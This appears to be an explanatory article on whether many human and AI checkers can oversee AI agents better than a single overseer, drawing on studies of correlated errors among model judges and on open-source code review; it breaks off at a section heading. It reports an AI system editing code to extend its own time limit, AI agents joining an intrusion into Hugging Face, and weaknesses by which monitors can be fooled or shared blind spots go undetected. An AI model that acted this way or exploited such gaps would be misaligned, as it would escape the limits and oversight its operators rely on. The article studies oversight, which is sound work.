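# Community-based oversight of AI agents: can many participants checking one another make AI systems safer?

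## What community oversight of AI agents is, and the argument for it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps, such as running code, browsing websites, editing files and sending messages, with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent receives a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes and repairing it, and decides which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop. People who use agents therefore delegate some judgment as well as labour. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) trace the problem to this delegation, because an agent can go wrong both when it turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions.

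Oversight means supervising agents so that someone can recognise their failures and deal with them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more fully, as one or more people deliberately monitoring how a system runs and what it produces, and intervening when they see a risk that calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

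Community oversight means having many participants, human or AI, check AI agents, with none of them acting as the sole supervisor. Here, a checker is any person or AI system that examines an agent's work or conduct for problems.

The more familiar arrangement relies on a single overseer, such as the developer, a regulator or a monitoring model. A developer can see more of its own agents than anyone else can, including the training data and internal logs, but it has a financial interest in selling them. A regulator has legal power and no such interest, but it knows mostly what companies tell it, often some time after the event. A monitoring model is a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. It can read everything at machine speed, but if it is the only check, anyone who learns how to fool it can escape oversight entirely. Community oversight keeps all three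 and adds other overseers.

Community oversight can exist under different forms of governance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes singular governance, where one organisation deploys every agent and alone decides what to enforce, from federated governance, where several organisations accept a common framework, and from polycentric governance, which emerges from independent participants with no central authority. Community oversight is often polycentric, but it concerns who checks the agents, not who makes the rules, so a single company could have it if it let outsiders read its logs and acted on what they reported.

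By Gaube and colleagues' definition, an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them. Community oversight departs from the definition on this point, because many members of a community appoint themselves. This takes few resources and brings in people whom no organisation would have thought to appoint, but it also means that nobody is at fault if the checking isn't done.

### Who takes part, and what each can see

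Users and volunteers see the results of an agent's work most directly. A user sees the task she set, the output, and whatever record of the agent's steps the product displays. A volunteer, such as the maintainer of a free software project, sees what agents submit to the project. Neither sees how the developer trained the model or what the same agent did for other customers.

Even when a user has a record of what the agents did, it may be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer. To check their work, a user would have had to read a log of 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

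Outside experts know a field or how to test AI systems, but they see only what they are given access to. Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies move with a light on and with it off, using the average speed of all the flies. An agent returned figures within the lab's tolerance, and anyone checking only the output would have passed it. When the researchers read through the agent's work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the group's average speed. Only someone who knows why biologists first compute a value for each fly would recognize this as a fault. Few people have that knowledge, and those in this lab examined runs only after the agent had finished.

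Other AI agents see the messages, shared files and code they exchange as they exchange them, including in places where no person is present. They can read a 7,230-word log in seconds. When they examine the work of agents with the same standing, they are doing peer review, as developers do when they read one another's code. They may not be independent, though, because the reviewer and the agent it reviews can be copies of the same model.

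### Five steps, and why the chances multiply

No matter who does it, checking prevents harm only if five things happen in order: the agent's conduct is visible to someone, someone notices the problem, someone correctly judges it to be a real fault rather than a harmless oddity, someone reports it, and someone with the power to stop or correct the agent acts.

Research on single overseers has arrived at similar requirements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions that a human overseer must all meet to be effective: causal power over the system, epistemic access (being in a position to know what matters), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Passi and Singh list knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They complain that builders concentrate on intervention, but a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press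 it.

A community can divide these conditions among different people, which is much of its attraction. One participant can know the field while another has the power to stop the agent. But the person who notices a problem usually cannot stop the agent, so they have to report it and convince someone who can, and who usually has not noticed the problem. A lone overseer with a stop button does not have to convince anyone.

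A real case gives the example some footing. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system named the AI Scientist, which was supposed to carry out research from the first idea to the written result. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, where it should have made the experiments run faster. Imagine an agent that does the same thing in front of a community of checkers. The chance that the edit appears in a log they can read is 0.9. If it appears there, the chance that somebody notices it is 0.6. The chance that this person recognises a broken limit, and does not take it for routine maintenance, is 0.8. The chance that she reports it is 0.7, and the chance that somebody with the necessary access acts on the report is 0.6. These figures are invented. Each is the chance of a step given that every earlier step has succeeded, so they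 multiply:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.18

No single step does worse than 0.6, and the community still stops fewer than one such edit in five.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far | Final result if this step alone were perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conduct is visible | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Someone notices | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Someone judges it correctly | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
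| Someone reports it | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Someone with power acts | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Extra checkers help mainly with noticing. If enough people join that somebody notices every visible edit, the share of edits stopped rises from 18% to 30%, and adding more people does not raise it further. If, in addition, only one report in ten led to action, the share would be about 5%. It can never exceed the success rate of the weakest step. Extra checkers may also help with judging, if they compare notes, and with reporting, since a second person can report what the first let pass (though each may assume that the other already has). They do not help if the company never publishes the log.

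The multiplication leaves out false alarms, which are reports of a problem where there is none. A larger crowd of checkers sends more false alarms as well as more real reports, and the people with power to act have to read both. If reports come in faster than those people can handle them, adding checkers can lead to fewer real problems being acted on, even though more are noticed.

### The argument for many checkers

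One reason to involve many parties, despite the handovers this creates, is that some problems do not belong to any single agent. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, illustrate this with a fleet of a hundred fishing boats. After a radio warning of whales, 90 boats turn back. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch, and the captains who turned back learn that restraint costs money. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents will face the same situation. Developers align models one at a time, training each to act in accordance with human values, but a group of aligned agents may still behave badly. Any real environment will also contain agents with other values or none. Norms, reputation and law give human captains some reason to turn back, but AI agents do not yet have an equivalent.

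A community that watches, reports and remembers might supply part of it. Whether a community would do this better than a single overseer depends on three premises, each of which could be false.

#### Different checkers see different faults

Programmers know a version of this premise as Linus's law, which says that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. Gaube and colleagues apply the idea inside organisations. An operator may watch individual outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that operators and developers are talking to each other. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep intellectual breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from a single superintelligent one. However, they are writing about discovery, and the groups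 that do it well may not be able to catch misconduct.

The checkers must actually differ from one another. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that nominally independent agents may share a model, training data and systematic mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence. Checkers have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose governing agents through markets with several layers of defence around them. They attach the same condition to their plan, saying that the layers are robust together if they fail in largely uncorrelated ways.

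Researchers could test the premise by planting known faults in agents' work, having the checkers examine it without conferring, and recording who finds which faults. If the premise holds, the group will find far more faults than its best member does alone, and additional checkers will keep finding new ones. If additional checkers find only faults that others have already found, the premise is false for that group, whatever its size.

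#### A single overseer can fail, or fall into the wrong hands

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) borrow from the founders of the United States the principle that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". They imagine a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI examining risk assessments by an executive agency's AI. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, likewise prefers several institutions with different powers to one sovereign. He expects a worse arrangement by default, in which a few platforms each govern their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between them. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) makes a similar case for having several agents, rather than one, make each decision, as a defence against a rogue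 agent.

An agent's only overseer is often its user. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were always in control. Passi and Singh respond that users often lack the time, knowledge and usable records to exercise that control, and so are blamed for failures that builders and employers helped cause. A more reliable agent can make this worse, because people stop watching a system that is nearly always right.

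Adding checkers removes the single point of failure only if they do not all depend on the same thing. Twenty organisations that read one company's doctored log are no safer than one. One party can also take control of a community, for instance by posing as many members. Evidence for the premise would be cases where the appointed overseer missed or hid a fault and someone else caught it and got it corrected. Evidence against it would be cases where everyone missed the fault, or where the would-be checkers took part in the wrongdoing, as about 700 AI agents did in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face that Törnberg recounts.

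#### Checking can grow with the number of agents

More than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers from 13 countries worked on this problem around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They concluded that humans cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. They also warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many confirmation prompts start to click yes without reading. They want people to decide at set points instead, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They proposed combining approval in advance, monitoring during the work, review in batches, and help from AI. Agents that prove reliable could be supervised less closely. They also found that developers, deployers, platforms and open-source projects each control only part of what an agent depends on. Dividing oversight among these professionals is still some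 way from relying on a community of volunteers, but it no longer requires one person to sign off on everything.

Others reach the same conclusion about scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents work at superhuman speed and interact with one another, and that some of their actions may be irreversible. Evans and colleagues compare today's main training method, in which people correct a model through feedback, to a parent correcting a child, and think it cannot scale to billions of agents. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that centralised oversight of large agent systems is possible, because so many parties contribute to each outcome.

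As AI agents multiply, a staff of fixed size can examine a shrinking share of them. A community might avoid this problem, because a new agent often comes with a user who has some reason to watch it, and the agent can itself check others. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from the newsletter AI Prospects, describes one such division of work, in which AI systems compete to find the problems in a plan, specialised agents carry it out, other systems monitor them and report, and humans choose which plan to follow.

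Even if the number of checkers grows in proportion to the number of agents, oversight may fall short, because some faults arise between agents and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 1,000 has 499,500, so ten times as many checkers would face about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs will never interact, which makes the real burden smaller, but it may still grow faster than the number of agents. Researchers could test the premise by measuring what share of agents' conduct is examined, and how long corrections take, as the population grows. The premise holds if that share stays steady and serious faults are still found. It fails if reports pile up unread, or if only the AI checkers keep pace and they miss faults that people would have caught.

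*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects to using AIs as checkers. It argues that if one AI will not do good work for you, more of them are unlikely to help, and that a complicated arrangement of AIs mostly makes the point of failure harder to see. On this view, a monitor has to be clever enough to recognise every trick but not so clever that it might turn on its owners.

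This objection doesn't apply to the human members of a community. But the number of people can't grow as fast as the number of agents, so keeping pace depends mostly on AI checkers, which are the most likely to share a model and its blind spots. A community that grows by adding copies of the same model may do much more checking without becoming much more diverse. How serious this problem is depends on how agents behave under particular rules, which Törnberg regards as an open empirical question. He proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models and tasks under different rules, then comparing how well each population corrects errors and whether it stays within its mandate.

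## How much each extra checker adds

The value of one more checker depends on how a community combines its checkers' reports. It can act when any checker raises an alarm, or it can follow a majority vote. Acting on any alarm suits searches for faults, because only one checker needs to find a real fault. Voting suits questions on which every checker has an opinion, such as whether an agent's summary of a document is accurate. Most research on panels of AI models concerns voting, and its results apply only partly to searches for faults.

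### When any alarm counts

Suppose each checker has a detection rate of p, meaning that it notices that share of the real problems. Suppose also that the checkers are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. One checker misses a given problem with probability 1 − p, and n checkers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Together they find this share of the problems:

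1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten checkers who each notice 20% of problems would together find 89% of them. The first adds 20 percentage points, the second 16, and the tenth less than 3.

False alarms accumulate by the same formula. If each checker wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, ten independent checkers together flag 18% of them. Because harmful actions are rare, most flags are wrong. The table assumes 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful.

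| Checkers | Harmful actions found | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per 1,000 actions | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 20 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 49% | 6% | 59 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% | 96 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 182 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 331 | 1.5% |

Going from one checker to ten catches about 3.5 more harmful actions and produces 162 more false alarms, or 47 for each extra catch. The next ten checkers catch only about half an action more on average, with roughly 310 false alarms for each extra catch. Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on how quickly somebody can dismiss a false alarm. A programmer can settle a report that comes with a failing test by running the test, but a report that an agent seemed evasive may take an afternoon to settle.

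In practice, several checkers may flag the same harmless oddity, which would mean fewer separate false alarms than the table shows. But they may also miss the same problems.

### When the majority decides

The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently. Then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25.

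If each voter is right less than half of the time, the theorem's conclusion reverses and larger panels do worse. This is common when checkers search for faults. If each checker detects 20% of harmful actions, a majority vote of nine would catch only about 2% of them. The vote would remove nearly all false alarms, but it would also discard almost all the faults that one especially good checker had found.

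An intermediate rule is to act only after at least two checkers raise an alarm. Under this rule, the ten checkers from the table would still find 62% of harmful actions while flagging only 1.6% of harmless ones, and about one flag in six would identify a harmful action. They would find more harmful actions than a single checker and flag fewer harmless ones. The rule works only if checkers rarely raise the same false alarm and often notice the same real problem.

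Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out how the best threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. The more harm it does to let a bad case through, the more approvals a committee should require, up to the point where one objection is enough to block. The best threshold also depends on how rare bad cases are. If 5 in 1,000 actions are harmful, a miss has to do 199 times as much harm as a false alarm before the two kinds of mistake carry equal weight.

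They tested this on 28 language models, which voted to approve or reject cases in four tasks. In one task, code review, 157 of 357 programs contained a planted fault that made an official test fail. Majority voting scored 60.25 on a scale where lower is better. Choosing the threshold based on the harm from wrong decisions, while assuming the models' errors were independent, lowered the score to 52.50. Accounting for correlated errors lowered it to 50.77. For these committees, then, dropping majority voting improved the score more than modelling the correlations did. The calculations assume honest checkers, so they don't cover thresholds that must withstand faulty or hostile participants.

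### The effective number of votes

Correlated errors limit how much a larger panel can achieve. Survey statisticians faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A pollster learns less from ten interviews in one household than from ten interviews in ten households, because people who live together tend to answer alike. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the lost information, and researchers now apply it to panels of AI models.

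For each checker, write down 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right. Compute the correlation between these lists for every pair of checkers, and call the average φ. If k checkers err equally often, the variance of their average error is the variance for one checker multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. Fully independent checkers would reach the same variance with a panel of this size:

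k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the effective number of votes. It equals k when φ is 0, and it equals 1 when φ is 1 because the checkers all give the same answer. For values of φ in between, it approaches 1/φ as the panel grows but never exceeds it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled, and took the most common human label as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above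 about 2.6, however many were added.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, and their majority scored about 94%. The real panel did worse than its best member on two other tasks. It scored 77.7% against 84.2% on a second set of sentence pairs, and 88.7% against 91.2% when the models chose the more plausible of two explanations. Finding the best judge requires knowing the correct answers, so a community can't always appoint it. Even weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, which requires the same knowledge, hardly helped.

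Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456.

Kohli also drew samples of ten human labels per case, which were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task. So people seem to err more independently than models, but the comparison favours people because the majority human label was the standard of correctness. Any mistake that most people shared was therefore counted as correct.

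Making the panel much larger does not remove the limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found that they provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinion as well as between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels would. Changing the panel's membership was more successful. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two strong but redundant models with weaker, less similar ones raised the paper's measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly.

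### Whether different developers' models help

An obvious remedy is to take each checker from a different company. How much this helps is disputed, partly because researchers compare different things.

Adding a different model helps more than running the same one again. When Li and Hai ran one model several times, the typical correlation between its runs was close to 1, and a majority of three runs was barely better than a single run. For models from different families, they estimated correlations of about 0.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for rough numerical estimates, with a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. At 0.59, however, even 30 answers, each from a different model, would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

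Using models from several companies instead of one gains much less. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another. The mistakes of more accurate models also coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

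In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that also accounts for how confident the models are. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. A checker that thinks like the agent it checks is therefore likely to be lenient as well as to add little. Goel and colleagues conclude that oversight needs diverse models, but the trend they found suggests that these are getting harder to find.

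The most discouraging figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though the models came from three different companies. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and the crowd on the forecasting site that supplied the questions was far more accurate than any of the models. The true difference in correlation between models and humans is probably smaller, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, and the human range comes from earlier research rather than from these questions. Spiro also had no pairs of models from the same company, so the study cannot show whether using different companies reduced the correlation a little or not at all.

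Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did make that comparison, using newer models that chose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two different prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from three companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. Across all the leading models in the test, pairs from different companies correlated at 0.42 and pairs of Google's Gemini models at 0.40. On this evidence, choosing models from different companies did not reduce the correlation. Kohli's result lies between this and that of Kim and colleagues. Pairs from the same family correlated at about 0.44 and other pairs at 0.39, but the three most similar pairs each combined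 models from different companies.

Mixing levels of ability did help in Hossain and colleagues' study. A leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority's accuracy also rose, but only to 91.5%, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the small models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Weaker models make different mistakes from leading ones, but they also make more mistakes, and their wrong answers count in the vote.

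A community that can run only a few AI checkers should therefore avoid using several runs of the same model, and should not assume that models from different companies make independent errors. It would do better to measure how correlated the checkers' errors are on cases with known answers.

### Problems that every checker misses

The effective number of votes measures how steady the average of many answers is, not how many faults a community's members find between them. When one member's alarm is enough to flag a problem, a weak checker who finds something everyone else overlooked is worth having, even if she would make a vote less accurate. The group is limited by the share of problems that none of its members can see.

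Suppose 30% of problems are invisible to every checker, perhaps because the evidence is in a log that none of them can read. To keep an average detection rate of 20%, each checker must find about 28.6% of the visible problems. Ten of them then find

0.7 × (1 − (1 − 0.286)^10) ≈ 0.68

or 68% of all problems, compared with 89% if nothing were invisible. Twenty would find just under 70%, and no number would find more. The correlation between two checkers' misses in this example is only about 0.11. By the voting formula, the ten would be worth about five independent checkers, and neither figure would alert anyone to the 30%.

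Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of checkers cannot determine how often all the checkers fail together. Suppose three checkers examine four faults. In one group, each checker misses a different one of the first three faults, and all three miss the fourth. In another group, all three find the first fault, and a different pair misses each of the other three. In both groups, each checker misses two faults and any two checkers share exactly one miss, so the correlations are identical. But the first group as a whole misses one of the four faults, while the second misses none.

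Chen then counted such joint failures. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations had predicted. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on 5. The answer format made a large difference. When graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model almost always picked the right answer, but when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, all of them failed on 10. Some of the success on multiple choice is presumably luck, just as a checker who flagged actions at random would sometimes be right under the rule that any alarm counts. The models were solving problems rather than checking work, and they date from mid-2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to oversight.

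Kim and colleagues found a comparable pattern in a simulated job market. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people independently. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but applicants had far fewer second chances than the number of firms would suggest.

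The two rules can give very different results. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. To benefit from the right answers that the vote missed, someone would need a way to test each answer on its merits. This is often possible when looking for faults, because a person who has been told where to look can confirm a fault that she would not have found herself.

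### How much human reviewers overlap

The best measurements of how people divide the work of finding faults come from scientific peer review. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave some submitted papers to two committees that did not communicate. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 of these papers into individual criticisms and comments, then grouped those that made the same point.

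A paper typically had seven or eight reviewers, who raised 27 distinct issues between them. One reviewer raised about 20% of these, two raised 35%, three 48%, four 60%, five 72% and six 83%. The first few figures nearly match the formula for independent checkers with a 20% detection rate. The later ones are higher because the list contains only issues that some reviewer raised, so all the reviewers together must reach 100%.

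In 81% of cases, only one reviewer raised the issue. A journal or software project that waited for a second person to report the same thing would miss most of the issues its reviewers found. Conference area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of papers, do something close to this. In the notes they wrote to explain decisions after each committee had reported, they included about 6% of the issues that one reviewer had raised, 27% of those that two had raised, and 57% of those that three or more had raised.

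This would make sense if agreement were a sign of truth, but Liu and colleagues found no evidence that it was. They had a language model check criticisms against the papers, and the papers contradicted 18% of the concrete ones. Criticisms that both committees raised were no more likely to hold up than those only one raised. The 18% may be too high, because the model read the final versions, where authors could have added what reviewers said was missing. But there is little reason to think this hid a large advantage for the criticisms both committees raised.

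### Estimating what everybody missed

Overlap between checkers' findings can also be used to estimate how much they all missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then take a second. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the more fish they estimate the lake holds. Using a version of this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that the reviewers of a typical paper would eventually raise about 90 issues if the conference kept adding similar reviewers. On average, one reviewer found 6% of the estimated total, and all of a paper's reviewers together found 31%.

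*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) works through an invented case in which three AI reviewers search 1,000 papers for ones worth publishing. They pick out 200, and human experts accept 120. Of those 120, each reviewer finds 30 that the other two miss, each pair finds 6 that the third misses, and all three find the remaining 12.

We can estimate how many good papers all three reviewers missed by setting aside everything the third reviewer picked. Of the remaining papers, the first two reviewers each found 30 that the other missed, and both found 6, so the first reviewer found 6 of the second's 36, or one in six. If he was equally good at finding papers the second had overlooked, his other 30 finds are one in six of 180 such papers, which leaves 150 that nobody found. Multiplying the two separate counts and dividing by the shared one gives the same result (30 × 30 / 6 = 150). The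 three reviewers therefore found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%.

The same arithmetic applies to faults in an agent's work, provided somebody has confirmed that the reported faults are real. It assumes that, among the items the other checkers missed, the second checker is at least as likely to find one that the first found as one that the first missed. This is reasonable if some faults are easier to see than others, and in that case 150 is a minimum. The assumption fails if the checkers have divided up the work. A security expert and a statistician may hardly ever report the same fault, and the formula would then give a high estimate of hidden faults even though the small overlap only reflects their different jobs.

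Overlap also can't reveal faults that are invisible to everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, 300 of them invisible, and two of the checkers from the earlier example. They would find about 57 faults in common and 143 each that the other missed. The formula would then estimate that 357 faults remained, but the true number would be 657, because the estimate covers only visible faults. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) similarly prove that when AI judges give scores, no analysis of their scores or disagreements can detect an error that they all share. To detect it, someone has to compare the scores with an outside standard.

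Chang and Zhang recommend an audit, in which an expert examines a random sample of what nobody flagged. In their example, a fourth reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 more good papers. Auditing 192 of the 800 papers nobody flagged would estimate how many good ones remained to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample does not have to grow with the number of checkers, and the audit requires no assumptions about how they work.

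Audits are harder when faults are rare. If 5 agent actions in 1,000 are harmful, a random sample of 192 contains about one harmful action on average, which is far too few to measure how often the checkers catch them. Auditors would have to examine many thousands of actions, or plant known faults and count how many the checkers find. Planting faults takes less work, but it only measures detection of the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

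## Open-source software: what public review of code finds and misses

Researchers can learn what a group of checkers misses by planting faults or by studying faults that are found later. Open-source software makes the second method possible on a large scale, because anyone can read its source code (the text that programmers write) and most projects keep every past version. When someone finds a flaw, researchers can trace it to the change that introduced it, see who approved that change, and count how many years the flaw was publicly visible.

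### How a change enters a project

A contributor, who may be a stranger, copies the code, edits the copy and proposes the changes as a patch. On GitHub, the largest site that hosts such projects, the proposal is a pull request, a page where people can discuss the whole change or comment on single lines. Developers of Linux, the operating-system core that runs most web servers, still propose and discuss patches by email. Their main mailing list gets about 1,400 messages a day, according to *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026).

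Reviewers then read the patch and either approve it or ask for changes. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for Google's Chrome browser. A satisfied reviewer replies "lgtm" (looks good to me). Otherwise the author revises the patch or argues the point, and each revision starts another round. Even after approval, only someone with write access can merge the patch into the project. That person is usually a maintainer, one of the people who run the project.

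Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, notes that one project might require approval from a reviewer who knows the relevant part of the program, while others do not review changes consistently.

| Step | Who may take it | When it affects ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose a change | Anyone | Not yet |
| Review it | Usually anyone may comment, but some projects count only certain people's approval | Not yet |
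| Merge it | Maintainers and others with write access | Not yet |
| Release it | Maintainers | When they install the release |
| Report a fault | Anyone | Not until a fix exists |
| Merge and release a fix | Maintainers | When they install the fix |

People who find a security flaw usually report it privately and, by convention, publish the details after 90 days. Anyone can check the code without being appointed, but fixing a fault for everyone still depends on a maintainer. A user who cannot persuade the maintainers can still fix her own copy.

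### Linus's law and the studies that tested it

The programmer Eric Raymond formulated Linus's law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The slogan about eyeballs is a short form of his claim that with enough co-developers and enough beta-testers, who try out early versions, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". His claim therefore covers people who use a program as well as people who read its code. Using a program reveals crashes and wrong results, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it.

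Robert Glass called the law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He objected that it lacked supporting evidence, and that research put the useful number of reviewers between two and four, beyond which each additional reviewer finds new bugs at a much lower rate. The lack of evidence is the more serious objection, because returns also diminish in the formula for independent checkers, yet ten checkers still find far more than three.

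Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested whether files changed by more developers were safer in the version of Linux that Red Hat distributed. Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), gives fuller figures. He counted the developers who had changed each of 10,454 files over 16 months, then checked in which files people found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, during the five years after release. The vulnerable files had been changed by an average of 5.0 developers, against 2.2 for the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if more developers made a file safer. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. Vulnerable files also had more developers on average in the code of the programming language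 PHP and of Wireshark, a network analysis program with only 19 developers.

Meneely counted people who edited a file, but Raymond's argument also covers people who only read the code. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, therefore counted reviewers, using 159,254 reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Files with more reviewers were also more often vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less often vulnerable if their reviewers had experience fixing security flaws.

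#### Do many contributors cause faults, or mark difficult code?

Occasional contributors could cause defects. Someone who edits a file once may break an assumption that its regular authors rely on. *The impact of code review coverage and code review participation* (McIntosh, 2014) found support for this in four releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. In all four, the parts of the program with more occasional contributors, each responsible for less than 5% of the changes, had more defects after release.

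But central, complicated code needs more changes, which bring in more people and create more chances for mistakes. In Meneely's Linux data, vulnerable files had gone through an average of 14 changes, compared with four for other files. People may also search important files harder and find more of their flaws. None of these researchers assigned developers to files at random, so they cannot separate these explanations. Difficult code probably accounts for much of the gap. Still, having many participants is no evidence that a file is safe, and who they are seems to matter more than how many there are. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, a study of Qt and the cloud-computing system OpenStack, reports that defects after release were more likely where a larger share of the reviewers lacked expertise.

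#### Does reviewing more of the code help?

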